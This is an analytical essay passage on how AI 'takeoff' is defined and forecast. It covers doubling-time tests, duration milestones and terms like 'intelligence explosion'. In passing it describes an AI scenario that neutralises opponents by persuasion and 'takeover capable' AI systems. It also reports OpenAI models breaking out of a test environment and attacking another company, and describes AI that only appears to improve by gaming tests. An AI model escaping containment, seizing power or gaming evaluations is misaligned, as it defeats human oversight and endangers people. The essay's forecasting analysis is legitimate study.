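Davidson also replaces Christiano's yes-or-no test with a scale based on the ratio of each doubling time to the next. If output doubles in 24 years, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow, and gives those in between neither label. His own best guess was a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, followed by ratios slightly below 2, so it could count as fast or fall in between. The Industrial Revolution falls in between, with ratios of about 2.7 and 2.5. The doubling of world output that ended in 1820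 took 223 years, the one that ended in 1870 took 83 years and the one that ended in 1913 took 33 years.

### Two smooth curves, two labels

Even if output measured AI's impact perfectly, the doubling test could give two smooth takeoffs different labels. Christiano showed this with a model of tripling and quadrupling AI output that held the rest of the economy constant. Suppose instead that the rest grows by 3 percent a year and AI starts at 0.5 percent of world output. AI's output triples every year in one world and quadruples every year in the other.

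Let *R* be the output of the rest of the economy, *A* the output of AI, and *g* the number by which AI's output multiplies each year. Total output begins to double within a year when

1.03*R* + *g*·*A* = 2(*R* + *A*)

which gives *A* = 0.97*R*/(*g* − 2). If AI's output triples, the doubling year begins when *A* is 0.97*R*. If it quadruples, the doubling year begins when *A* is only 0.485*R*. In both worlds, total output four years earlier was about 0.9*R*, nearly all of it from the rest of the economy.

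| | AI output triples yearly | AI output quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling year begins after | 4.9 years | 3.4 years |
| AI's share of output by then | 49% | 33% |
| Growth in total output over the previous four years | 2.2-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Christiano's label | slow | fast |

(The last column assumes that the same growth rates already held for a few months before the start.)

The dividing line between slow and fast takeoff is at about 3.2-fold growth a year. AI's starting share changes when the doubling year comes, but not whether the takeoff is slow or fast. Both takeoffs are economic, because no AI attacks anybody in either one, so "fast" in Christiano's sense doesn't mean "atomic".

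How often output is measured can also change the label. If it is measured only on each anniversary of the start, the economy with quadrupling AI grows by 4, 9, 24, 71 and 161 percent in successive years. The first recorded one-year doubling is in the fifth year, after output has multiplied by 2.4 over the previous four, so the takeoff counts as "slow" even though it was "fast" when output was measured continuously.

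The model adds AI's output to everyone else's, as if AI could only replace people. Christiano's comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argued that in the real economy, people and AI might produce more together than separately. Total output would then rise earlier, which favours "slow". One such effect is that AI would be able to do short tasks much earlier than long ones, so people would still be needed for the long ones. He gave perhaps a 30 percent chance that this effect alone would be enough to make takeoff clearly slow. Another commenter thought the benefit of combining people with AI was small enough to ignore.

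Christiano also listed reasons to expect a faster takeoff. One is that few people work on AI research, but AI systems might do almost nothing else. AI would then start to speed up its own progress once it matched millions of researchers, long before it matched billions of workers.

Christiano thought that takeoff would probably be fast on some measures of output and slow on others, depending on how highly AI research was valued relative to other intellectual work. The most generous reading of his forecast, he wrote, would use the prices that "alien accountants" would assign if they knew how much each activity would eventually be worth. He considered a fast takeoff fairly unlikely at those prices. But no statistical office can publish them, so the version of the test that gives the clearest answers can't be carried out in practice.

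### Proofs and productivity in 2026

AI's abilities can run far ahead of its economic output, as they did in 2026. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how closely computers can approximate the best answers to many hard problems, as *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, October 2026) describes. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, as *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports.

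AI's role in AI research was growing too. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

The economic figures are much less dramatic. US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, November 2026). At that rate, output would double in about 16 years; doubling in four years would require growth of about 19 percent a year. Output per hour was only 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*, November 2026).

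So in some fields capability takeoff is well ahead of economic impact, and anyone watching only GDP would have missed it. In 2024, the commenter who proposed economic/atomic expected something like this, arguing that laboratories can improve their models faster than anyone can put the existing ones to work. OpenAI's o1 was already "PhD level" in many domains, but a better model seemed likely to supersede it before it had replaced much human labour.

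The gap doesn't show which kind of takeoff is coming. In the example where AI's output triples each year, total output grows by 4 percent in the first year and 6 percent in the second, even though AI's output has multiplied by nine. Two years before an economic takeoff becomes obvious, the economy could therefore seem to be in an ordinary boom, and the same figures could also come before an atomic takeoff.

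The figures also measure the wrong thing in some ways. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds almost nothing to GDP, because nobody buys it. Building a data centre adds to GDP immediately, even if the AI it runs never brings in any revenue. Christiano's test uses world output over several years, not one country's output in one quarter.

AI's revenue might give an earlier signal than GDP, but participants in a LessWrong discussion disagreed over whether it is evidence for either side. One supposed that somebody who expects a sudden takeoff thinks AI's yearly revenue just before it is equally likely to fall in any of the six factors of ten between $10 million and $10 trillion. Passing $1 billion without a sudden takeoff would rule out a third of those possibilities, and passing $100 billion would rule out two thirds. Somebody who expects a gradual takeoff predicted both milestones, so the odds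 should shift towards that view, by a factor of 1.5 at the first milestone and a total of 3 by the second.

Another participant objected that the sudden view makes no such prediction, because if the dangerous AI will be of a different kind from today's, the revenue of today's AI is a separate question. The law of conservation of energy likewise doesn't predict the half-life of tritium, and nobody counts that against it. The first participant answered that the sudden view must at least predict that ordinary AI won't transform the world beforehand, because otherwise the takeoff would already have been gradual. That follows from the definition of a gradual takeoff, though it leaves open how much revenue counts as a transformation.

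### Trouble with the words

The commenter's definition doesn't put a number on "transformative economic growth", so two people could look at the same decade and disagree about whether an economic takeoff had happened. For example, growth of 10 percent would have impressed Yudkowsky, while Christiano's test requires the economy to double in four years.

Some takeovers also fit neither word. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government gathers all the major computing centres in the country and trains a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI is clever enough to neutralise its opponents by persuasion, so the point of no return soon passes. It is too expensive to change the economy until costs fall, and output then doubles over four years before it doubles in one. The takeover came before any economic transformation, but the AI did nothing physically drastic. "Atomic"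 could be stretched to cover any takeover that precedes rapid growth, but it would then lose its only concrete meaning.

The Dyson sphere poses the opposite problem, because it could be both "economic" and "atomic". Yudkowsky was willing to count an AI's consumption of the solar system as output, which would make building the sphere the fastest economic growth in history as well as a drastic physical act.

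Arnold raised a different objection to a similar pair, economic/unilateral, calling it "a bit too opinionated about the mechanism involved". Arnold wasn't confident that the mechanism would be decisive, and doubted that it mattered much for strategy. The objection applies only partly to economic/atomic. Predicting an economic takeoff means predicting that growth will come first, but it doesn't require any account of how AI improves. "Atomic" implies more, because it describes an AI that acts alone and physically. A forecaster who only expects progress to be abrupt would be claiming too much by using it.

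"Atomic" is also confusing for newcomers. It suggests nuclear weapons to most people and nanotechnology to readers of Yudkowsky, and the commenter had to disclaim the second meaning in the proposal. Another commenter in the same discussion wrote of the biggest "atomic jumps in capability", meaning jumps that can't be divided into smaller ones. In that sense, an economic takeoff could contain atomic jumps. "Economic" is less confusing, but it suggests that the effects would be limited to the economy, although growth fast enough to double world output in a year would disrupt far more than that.

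### Where progress happens

The commenter who suggested economic/unilateral offered it as an alternative to external/internal. In an external takeoff, many people and firms contribute to progress across the economy and the wider world of research. In an internal takeoff, an AI system, or a group of them, improves itself in a way that outsiders can't follow. The commenter thought that continuous/discontinuous missed the real difference, because even an internal takeoff advances in small steps from the AI's point of view. An internal takeoff differs from an external one because almost nothing besides the AI affects it. The commenter admitted that there was probably a continuum between the two.

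Anthropic's research in 2026 is somewhere along that continuum. Claude does a growing share of the work, people supervise it, and the company publishes only part of what it learns.

Another reader preferred isolated/integrated, if that was the important distinction. Those terms are easier to guess the meaning of than external/internal, which don't make clear what progress is external to. Both pairs describe how AI improves, while economic/atomic describes what it does to the world, so either term from one of those pairs can be combined with either economic or atomic. For example, a takeoff would be internal and economic if an AI improved itself in isolation but sold its services and doubled world output before it threatened anyone.

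Concentrated/distributed describes how many projects share in the progress. One commenter on Arnold's post found smooth/sharp and soft/hard too abstract. When picturing the scenarios concretely, the commenter mainly noticed whether takeoff happened within a single AI, project, company or country, or across many. People who explain why a fast takeoff matters often end up discussing this distinction, for instance by saying that a few actors would hold all the leverage. The commenter also hoped that the pair would prompt better questions, such as how one laboratory would outcompete all the others. The pair also draws attention to concentrated power, which is dangerous whether people misuse the AI or the AI pursues goals of its own.

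Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated much the same question in 2008, in terms of local versus global takeoff. More recently, the researcher Richard Ngo, quoted in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, preferred a spectrum from concentrated takeoff, within one organisation in one country, to distributed takeoff, involving many organisations and countries. The post agrees that this matters for forecasts and policy, but says that discussions of concentration tend to lack clarity. For example, if one company owned every advanced model and rented them to ten thousand others, ownership would be concentrated but use would be distributed.

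## Durations and milestones in place of labels

Instead of calling takeoff fast or slow, a forecaster can name a start, an end and the time between them. "Three years from AI that can do all of a company's coding to superintelligence" is clumsier than "fast takeoff", but everyone who hears it will picture the same interval.

A commenter on *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* thought two-word choices convey too little and wanted people to give durations and milestones instead. They pointed out that one person's "slow" means more than ten years and another's means more than six months. People also disagree about when takeoff starts and ends. Some would measure from when AI doubles the speed of AI research, and others from when AI makes that research ten times as fast. Some would stop measuring only near the limits of intelligence.

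Arnold's reply, that the words work as a scale, is good enough for most conversation. Someone who says "I now expect a slower takeoff than I did last year" has told you how their forecast changed without giving a number. But you can compare two people's forecasts only if both people measure the same interval.

### Units and triples

One commenter suggested putting the unit of time in the name, as in "days-long takeoff", "months-long takeoff" and "years-long takeoff". These names are easy to say and give the rough length of a takeoff, but they don't specify when it starts or ends. Another commenter joked that a days-long takeoff would leave plenty of time for hypersonic missiles to destroy all of Meta's data centres. The serious reply was that this would be true only if somebody knew the takeoff was happening, so planners need a starting point that people can recognise at the time.

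The x/y/z forecasts from Arnold's poll give the years to transformative AI, to fully human-level AI and to superintelligence. The proposer's forecast was 1.5/1/0.5 and the friend's was 4/2/0.1. The proposer was writing from the standpoint of mid-2024 but didn't say where each count begins. The second and third numbers must count from the previous milestone, because if they all counted from the day of the forecast, the proposer would be expecting superintelligence a year before transformative AI. A third example, 20/80/never, could mean that human-level AI arrives in 80 years or in 100, depending on where the second count begins.

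| | 1.5/1/0.5 | 4/2/0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | end of 2025 | mid-2028 |
| Human-level AI | end of 2026 | mid-2030 |
| Superintelligence | mid-2027 | five weeks after human-level AI |
| From transformative AI to superintelligence | 1.5 years | 2.1 years |
| From human-level AI to superintelligence | 6 months | 5 weeks |

The proposer expects a faster takeoff than the friend does if takeoff starts at transformative AI, but a slower one if it starts at human-level AI, as it does in Bostrom's definition. Treating "fast" as a scale doesn't settle which of them is right to use the word.

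One weakness of the triples is that the thread never defined "transformative". The proposer's first date passed about a year ago, and people could still argue whether that part of the forecast came true.

### Choosing the start and the end

Different starting and ending milestones suit different purposes. The reader who wanted to talk about durations cared most about the time from the first transformatively useful AI to AI that is far beyond people in general. They also cared about a narrower gap, from AI that can triple the labour going into research and development to AI that makes top human scientists obsolete. The latter AI needn't be much cleverer than those scientists.

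The commenter who objected to two-word labels was more interested in governments, and proposed measuring the time from "wakeup" to "takeover capable AIs". Wakeup is when AI becomes capable enough that senior officials realise AGI and superintelligence are coming. AI is takeover capable when a group of systems working together could take over the world if they wanted to. Any unprecedented government action that could still make a difference would have to happen between these two points.

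This interval depends on more than AI, as the commenter admitted. Wakeup depends on who is in office, and a takeover depends on how well institutions can fight back. If officials noticed a year earlier, the interval would be a year longer with no change in the technology. That makes sense for a measure of time to act, but not for a measure of AI progress. Some people think even superintelligence could never take over, and for them the interval has no end.

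Another suggestion in the thread was to measure the time between the first incident that kills thousands of people and the first that kills hundreds of millions. Both events would be hard to miss, but the measure can't be applied to a takeoff in which nobody dies, and it can only be calculated after hundreds of millions of people have died, which is too late to help.

On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls both "AGI" and "superintelligence" very slippery and proposes watching physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. Cotra asks how many years of progress these fields make in each calendar year, measured at the pace human researchers have kept up for the last twenty years. Someone who expects a fast takeoff might answer "one or two" until AI is far more capable than people, and then "hundreds". This measures a rate instead of a duration, and two people can compare their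 answers without agreeing on what AGI is.

### Baumann's share of the economy

In *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, Baumann objects to "human-level" as a starting point because AI's abilities are so uneven. By the time AI matches people at its worst intellectual task, it will probably be vastly better at most of the others, so human-level AI would mark the end of the transition.

He proposes measuring how long autonomous AI systems take to grow from, say, 10 percent of the world economy to 90 percent. To see whether the change is accelerating, he would compare the time from 50 to 90 percent with the time from 10 to 50.

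When AI accounts for 10 percent of output, it produces one ninth as much as everything else, and at 90 percent it produces nine times as much, so AI has to grow 81-fold relative to the rest of the economy. If AI's output grows *g*-fold a year and the rest grows by 3 percent, the transition takes ln 81 / ln(*g*/1.03) years. That is 4.1 years if AI's output triples every year and 3.2 years if it quadruples. Under Christiano's doubling test, the first takeoff is slow and the second is fast, but by Baumann's measure they differ by less than a year. In each case, AI's share takes as long to rise from 10 to 50 percent as from 50 to 90 percent, because both steps require AI to grow ninefold relative to the rest of the economy.

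Recent revenue growth is close to the faster case. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated that the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. The group noted that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

Baumann also questions measuring takeoff in clock time. If the whole world is moving twenty times faster when powerful AI arrives, a great deal might still happen during a short takeoff. He therefore suggests two other measures. Economic time is based on growth, so if output normally doubles in about 20 years, any two doublings count as 40 years, however quickly they happen. Political time is based on changes in the relative power of people, institutions and values, so ten years of it contain ten times as much change as an average year does now. He thinks a takeoff could easily be fast in clock time and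 much slower in economic or political time.

But economic time doesn't combine well with his own measure. Suppose AI's output adds to everyone else's and the rest of the economy hardly grows. If AI's share of total output rises from 10 to 90 percent, total output grows ninefold. That is a little over three doublings, or 63 years of economic time, whether the transition takes a decade or a month. Economic time also stops working if growth is zero or negative.

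In a footnote, Baumann mentions a different problem with political time, which is that converting it to normal years depends on how power shifts. Ten times a normal year's change takes ten normal years if power shifts in a steady direction, but a hundred if it drifts at random, because the total change then grows only with the square root of time. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* mentions another alternative to clock time, the amount of work needed to align the systems, which may matter more but is harder to measure.

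### Davidson's durations

AI's share of the economy can lag well behind what AI can do. Baumann addressed this by asking, if necessary, how much of the economy AI *could* take over if people deployed it. Davidson built his 2023 model around a similar question. He dropped "slow" and "fast" and stated the length of takeoff in ordinary units of time, according to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*.

Davidson measures takeoff from when AI could readily perform 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in the world economy, weighted by their economic value around the time he was writing, to when it could perform all of them. Bostrom's measure starts only at that end point. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson explained that he thought people disagreed more about the time between AI that is hugely important but below human level and AI at human level. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives the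 model's median takeoff length as 3.6 years and its median date for AGI as 2045.

Davidson also gave his own probabilities. He did so for two clocks, one based on tasks across the whole economy and one based only on tasks in AI research and development:

| Takeoff runs from 20% to 100% of | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| cognitive tasks in the world economy | 25% | 50% | 80% |
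| tasks in AI research and development | 10% | 30% | 70% |

(All of these assume that AGI arrives by 2100.)

Both rows describe the same expected events. Davidson thought AI research would be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. He expected that by the time AI could do 20 percent of all cognitive tasks, it would already be doing more than 20 percent of AI research, and progress would have sped up. The period in the second row therefore starts earlier and includes some years of slower progress.

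Timing takeoff by a different definition lowered the chance that it would take less than a year by 15 percentage points. Davidson also tried reducing one of the main inputs, the computing power needed for AGI, to a hundred-thousandth of his median estimate. That raised the chance by the same amount, to about 40 percent.

The figures are now mainly of historical interest, because computing power and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson assumed. *Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 rerun with newer data, moved the projected date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to about 2030. It also found that takeoff would probably be slow from the AI of 2025 to AGI, and fast from AGI to superintelligence. "Slow" and "fast" are clear here because each describes a period with a stated start and end.

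### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

The AI Futures Project mostly avoids the term "AGI" and uses five narrower milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | match the best human at choosing and interpreting experiments, and so replace all the human researchers |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | beat the company's best researcher by twice the gap between that researcher and the median one |
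| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | at least match the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial Superintelligence | beat the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, gave a 30 percent chance that the step from Automated Coder to superintelligence would take less than a year, and a 60 percent chance that it would take less than three years. The model's own figures were lower, at 26 and 43 percent. The model leaves out AI that designs and builds chips, which Lifland thought would help when better software alone wasn't enough.

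Superintelligence can be defined as exceeding the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. This sets a specific threshold, which most definitions don't, but the threshold depends on the scale used to measure the gap. If the best human does twice as much work as the median professional, the threshold is four times the median professional's output on a linear scale and eight times on a logarithmic one.

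Forecasters also make different assumptions about what happens between the milestones. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, published by the research organisation Forethought, models AI improving its own software without any extra computing power. The AI Futures Project's model lets computing power keep growing and focuses on how fast AI gets better at choosing experiments. In its median case, better choices alone wouldn't sustain an explosion, because each doubling of research speed would take 20 percent longer than the last. The doublings did get faster in 38 percent of its simulations. Durations from the two models are therefore not interchangeable, even if they have the same start and end milestones.

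The group revised its forecasts twice in the following months. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Then *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) slowed the modelled takeoff somewhat, because a better training method helps only once developers have trained a new model with it. One forecaster also set a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of the simulations to allow for unknown delays.

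The forecasters had been inconsistent about whether they were predicting what would happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. In the same update, they switched to forecasting only the second. A government that read "two years" as a plain prediction would be ignoring the possibility that it might intervene.

Others expect much longer gaps. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a "persistent bottleneck" view, in which superintelligence could arrive a decade or more after AI fully automates research and development. Hardware, data or theoretical insights that AI can't easily speed up might delay progress.

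Dates for single milestones also depend heavily on definitions. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for full automation of labour. Kokotajlo's date of 2028 is 19 years earlier than the first of these, but it is for replacing one company's programmers, which is a much lower bar than outperforming people at every task. The gap comes from both disagreement and different definitions, and the two dates alone don't show how much each contributes.

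A forecaster who wants to convey the length of takeoff has to state it directly, as Lifland did, because subtracting one median date from another can give a very different length. Suppose a forecaster considers three worlds equally likely. An Automated Coder arrives in 2027 and superintelligence in 2035 in the first world, 2029 and 2030 in the second, and 2033 and 2034 in the third. The median dates are 2029 and 2034, five years apart. But takeoff lasts eight years in the first world and one year in each of the others, so its median length is one year.

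### Uneven abilities

Every milestone in these forecasts marks a single level of ability, but AI reaches that level at different times in different skills. The AI Futures Project's model has AI automate coding first and then match the best researchers' judgement. By mid-2026, preliminary tests by P-Zero Research suggested that Claude Opus 5 already matched expert humans' judgement on research tasks with checkable answers, while people were still writing and supervising code. If AI gains the second skill before the first, the gap between the two milestones shrinks to nothing, and takeoff looks short mainly because the measurement starts late, when coding is automated. Baumann raises the same objection to "human-level AI", a broader threshold.

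Percentages of tasks have this difficulty too. Davidson remarked that machines may have automated more than 80 percent of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that came nowhere near automating the rest. AI could likewise automate 20 percent of today's tasks long before it was close to automating them all. For the same reason, his definition has to specify which year's tasks count.

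Cotra deals with unevenness by asking what would happen to a whole field if all the people left. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three thresholds:

- **Adequacy:** AI could keep the field moving forward without people, however slowly.
- **Parity:** removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people would.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people would speed things up, as it does in chess, where a human partner is now only a burden to a computer.

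Farming hasn't even reached adequacy, because although yields would collapse without machinery, there would be no harvest without people. For AI research, Cotra expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. Takeoff would then last about three years if measured from adequacy, or one year if measured from parity. Cotra also applies the thresholds to making chips, power plants and everything else AI needs, and expects this production to reach them later.

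Under these definitions, AI can be weak at some tasks as long as the whole field can carry on. But people may not notice when AI reaches the first milestone, adequacy, because no company would hand all its research to AI that could barely manage it. Cotra wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that AI had already reached it. Cotra also warns that changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast of anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

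However, forecast dates are much less sensitive to some thresholds than to others. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects to using time horizons because a single uncertain parameter, for how much their growth accelerates, can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. In mid-2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, an Automated Coder at an uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus one. The uplift minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Setting the threshold at 32, as in the median case of the group's full model, adds less than four months.

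The starting value is a bigger problem. If AI were speeding programmers up by only 4 percent, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the same calculation would give 44 months. Experiments could measure today's uplift more accurately, but they can't determine which time horizon should count as full automation.

### Shape and the leader

A single duration doesn't describe the path, and according to Ord, the growth could change character several times along the way. Adding milestones helps, though it also adds definitions to argue about. The three numbers in the 4/2/0.1 forecast show that its author expects the last step to be very sudden, and dates for all five of the AI Futures Project's milestones would give a rough curve.

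A takeoff's duration also doesn't show who is ahead. The AI Futures Project's first three milestones concern a single leading company, so the forecast would be the same whether its nearest rival was a week or two years behind. According to the mid-2026 update, the best Chinese models were about four months behind the leaders on Epoch AI's index, and the true gap might be larger. That is a small head start in a six-year takeoff, but in a six-month takeoff the leader would be two thirds of the way to superintelligence before the follower began. Cotra asks how large a lead in other technology a six-month lead in AI would produce. If it produced a centuries-long lead in weapons, the leading country could probably impose its will on all the others.

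## Which terms caught on, and whether connotation should decide

No pair from Arnold's poll became standard. In 2025 and 2026, company leaders, forecasters and journalists used several sets of terms, and some prominent documents replaced "takeoff" with two older terms, "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement".

### The poll's result

Readers voted on each option separately, so several could do well at once. While voting was still open, the commenter who proposed economic/atomic described smooth or gradual, as opposed to sharp or abrupt, as "the current top-voted terms". A reader who asked to see the options in order of popularity was told "alas not easily". Archived copies of *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* list the options without vote counts, so they don't show which pair finished first.

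Even a clear winner in the poll would have reflected only the preferences of people in one LessWrong thread. A commenter told Arnold that anyone trying to change the vocabulary should settle on one option first. The criticism is fair, because a new term helps only if people adopt the same one, and the poll offered about a dozen pairs of terms.

### Altman's gentle singularity

Sam Altman's short June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* used much of the debate's vocabulary. He wrote that "the takeoff has started" and called AI tools that help researchers "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He described technological progress as exponential and "one smooth curve", and ended by hoping that we scale "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence".

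Altman uses "takeoff" here to mean a transition that has already begun, and "singularity" to mean that transition as a whole. He didn't mean a quantity that becomes infinite, since he also wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit".

Altman's use of "exponential" is partly accurate. He said the curve always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, which is true from every point on an exponential. If ability doubles every year, it is always 32 times higher than it was five years earlier and will be 32 times higher again five years later. But Altman also suggested that AI might let people do ten years of research in one year, or even in a month. The doubling time would then shrink, which makes growth explosive in the poll's sense. The commenter who proposed exponential/explosive liked "exponential" because it doesn't sound restful, but it sounds very restful where Altman puts it, between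 "smoothly" and "uneventfully".

A reporter for Fortune (2025) explained "takeoff" as the moment when AI begins to improve itself, and inferred from the word "gentle" in Altman's title that he belonged to the slow, or at least "slowish", camp. The reporter may be right, but an adjective in a title is weak evidence, especially since Altman also wrote that by 2035 people might go from solving high-energy physics one year to starting to colonise space the next. The reporter's definition is also hard to square with the word "slow", because a moment has no duration.

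Other readers noticed how reassuring the title was. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* called the essay serious, but said its attempt to persuade began with the title, which suggests that the impact will be "big but manageable and even mundane". Zvi Mowshowitz was more hostile in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He thanked Altman for sharing his thoughts, but objected that the essay was trying to convince people everything would be fine, when by default it wouldn't be.

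A year later Altman dropped the adjective, saying in a July 2026 interview, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk wrote much the same on X after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts two meanings of the word. Kurzweil uses it for an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict technological progress, whereas Altman's singularity starts while people are still in control and daily life seems normal. An analyst interviewed for the article said the singularity hadn't arrived, because by his definition people must have lost control of AI, and AI must set its own goals and be able to sustain itself.

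### Recursive self-improvement

"Recursive self-improvement" (RSI) has moved from theory into company documents. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, credits a report by Anthropic with bringing the idea to prominence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, uses the term for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that "we are not there yet".

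This is a much stricter standard than Altman's. His "larval version" consists of people using AI to do research faster, so by his account an early form of self-improvement was already under way in 2025. Yudkowsky's 2008 meaning, an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms, differs from both.

Critics of the companies also use the term "recursive self-improvement". The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) defines it as "AI that can build itself". In December 2025, OpenAI described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers don't share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

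Neither Anthropic's definition nor the Future of Life Institute's gloss includes a speed. In September, the journalist Olson (2026) added one in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, explaining the term as AI systems improving themselves "rapidly". Suppose an AI designs and trains its successor without human help, each generation takes three months, and each is 2 percent better than the last. After a year, the AI is about 8 percent better. That fits Anthropic's definition, but few people would call it rapid.

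### From "takeoff" to "intelligence explosion"

Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" has also come back into use. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described it as a theoretical term that had long been confined to AI safety circles but now appeared in a public warning from Anthropic.

Good didn't say how fast the explosion would be. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it partly by speed, as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances "into months or less". Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. Davidson is also an author, but although his 2023 report was about "takeoff speeds", the main text of the new paper doesn't use the word "takeoff".

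The definition still covers a wide range. Two years of progress in eleven months is a speedup of about 2.2 times, and ten years in one month is a speedup of 120 times. METR found a doubled pace at Anthropic, just short of the first figure. Chan and colleagues give an example from the middle of the range, in which the pace rises tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's rate takes about five weeks.

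The AI Futures Project has used both "takeoff" and "intelligence explosion". Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* was accompanied by a "Takeoff Forecast", which Ord cites, and its mid-2026 update still described a modelled "takeoff". Its November 2026 update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". These documents are too few to show which term is more common, but they suggest that people who know the older term well sometimes choose the newer one.

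The choice between "takeoff" and "explosion" affects which question people ask. A takeoff can be slow or fast, so people naturally ask how fast it will be. Because an explosion is fast by definition, they ask instead whether it will happen or, as in the AI Futures Project's title, when. Someone who expects a transition lasting twenty years can call it a slow takeoff, but with the newer term they can only deny that there will be an explosion. The same events could also be both a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense and an intelligence explosion, for example if world output doubled over four years before AI research suddenly became ten times as fast.

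People are already adding adjectives to the new nouns. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research won't quickly produce superintelligence in other fields, because AI needs practice on real problems and can get it only through use across the economy. Reed uses "Goodhart Singularity" for the outcome in which an AI improving itself in an isolated data centre gets better at passing tests and only appears to approach superintelligence. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.) Reed credits the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel with the contrasting phrase "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". This contrast resembles the distinction between isolated and integrated takeoff in Arnold's thread.

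### "Gradual" and "rapid" in research papers

Sarma and colleagues make a careful attempt to use the older vocabulary in their April 2026 survey of AGI forecasting for the policy research organisation RAND. They give Bostrom's and Christiano's definitions, warn that the two can diverge, and say they will mainly follow Bostrom's, which concerns ability rather than the economy. They then label the main positions "gradual takeoff" and "rapid takeoff".

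The new labels, "gradual" and "rapid", can also be confusing. The survey describes Christiano's slow takeoff as "still extremely rapid by historical standards" just before using "rapid" for the opposing view. Its gradual takeoff would unfold over years, and its rapid one corresponds to Bostrom's "fast" or "moderate". But Bostrom's moderate takeoff lasts months or years, so a two-year takeoff could be called either gradual or rapid.

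A more serious slip concerns Davidson's model. The survey describes his takeoff speeds as the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems, but Davidson's measure ends at human-level AI. A few lines later it gives endpoints much closer to his. An official who remembered only the first description might think Davidson was forecasting several years of warning *after* human-level AI, when his forecast was for the years before it. This resembles the harm Arnold predicted, though the cause here is a mistake about where takeoff starts and ends, not the word "slow". (Language models did the primary drafting of the survey, and people directed, checked and revised it, so its wording is uncertain evidence of what forecasters themselves prefer.)

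Some academic writers don't separate the terms. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, treats "fast take-off", "explosive take-off" and a "sharper, discontinuous leap" as the same prediction, and argues that smooth progress counts against all of them. That doesn't follow if the terms have separate meanings, because growth can be very fast without any jumps, as in a double exponential.

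El Louadi also noted that Good's word "ultraintelligence" had largely disappeared from serious research, and took this as a sign of growing consensus against speculation about runaway AI. But researchers can stop using a word without giving up the idea, and less than a year later Chan and colleagues revived Good's other term.

### Clear words and persuasive ones

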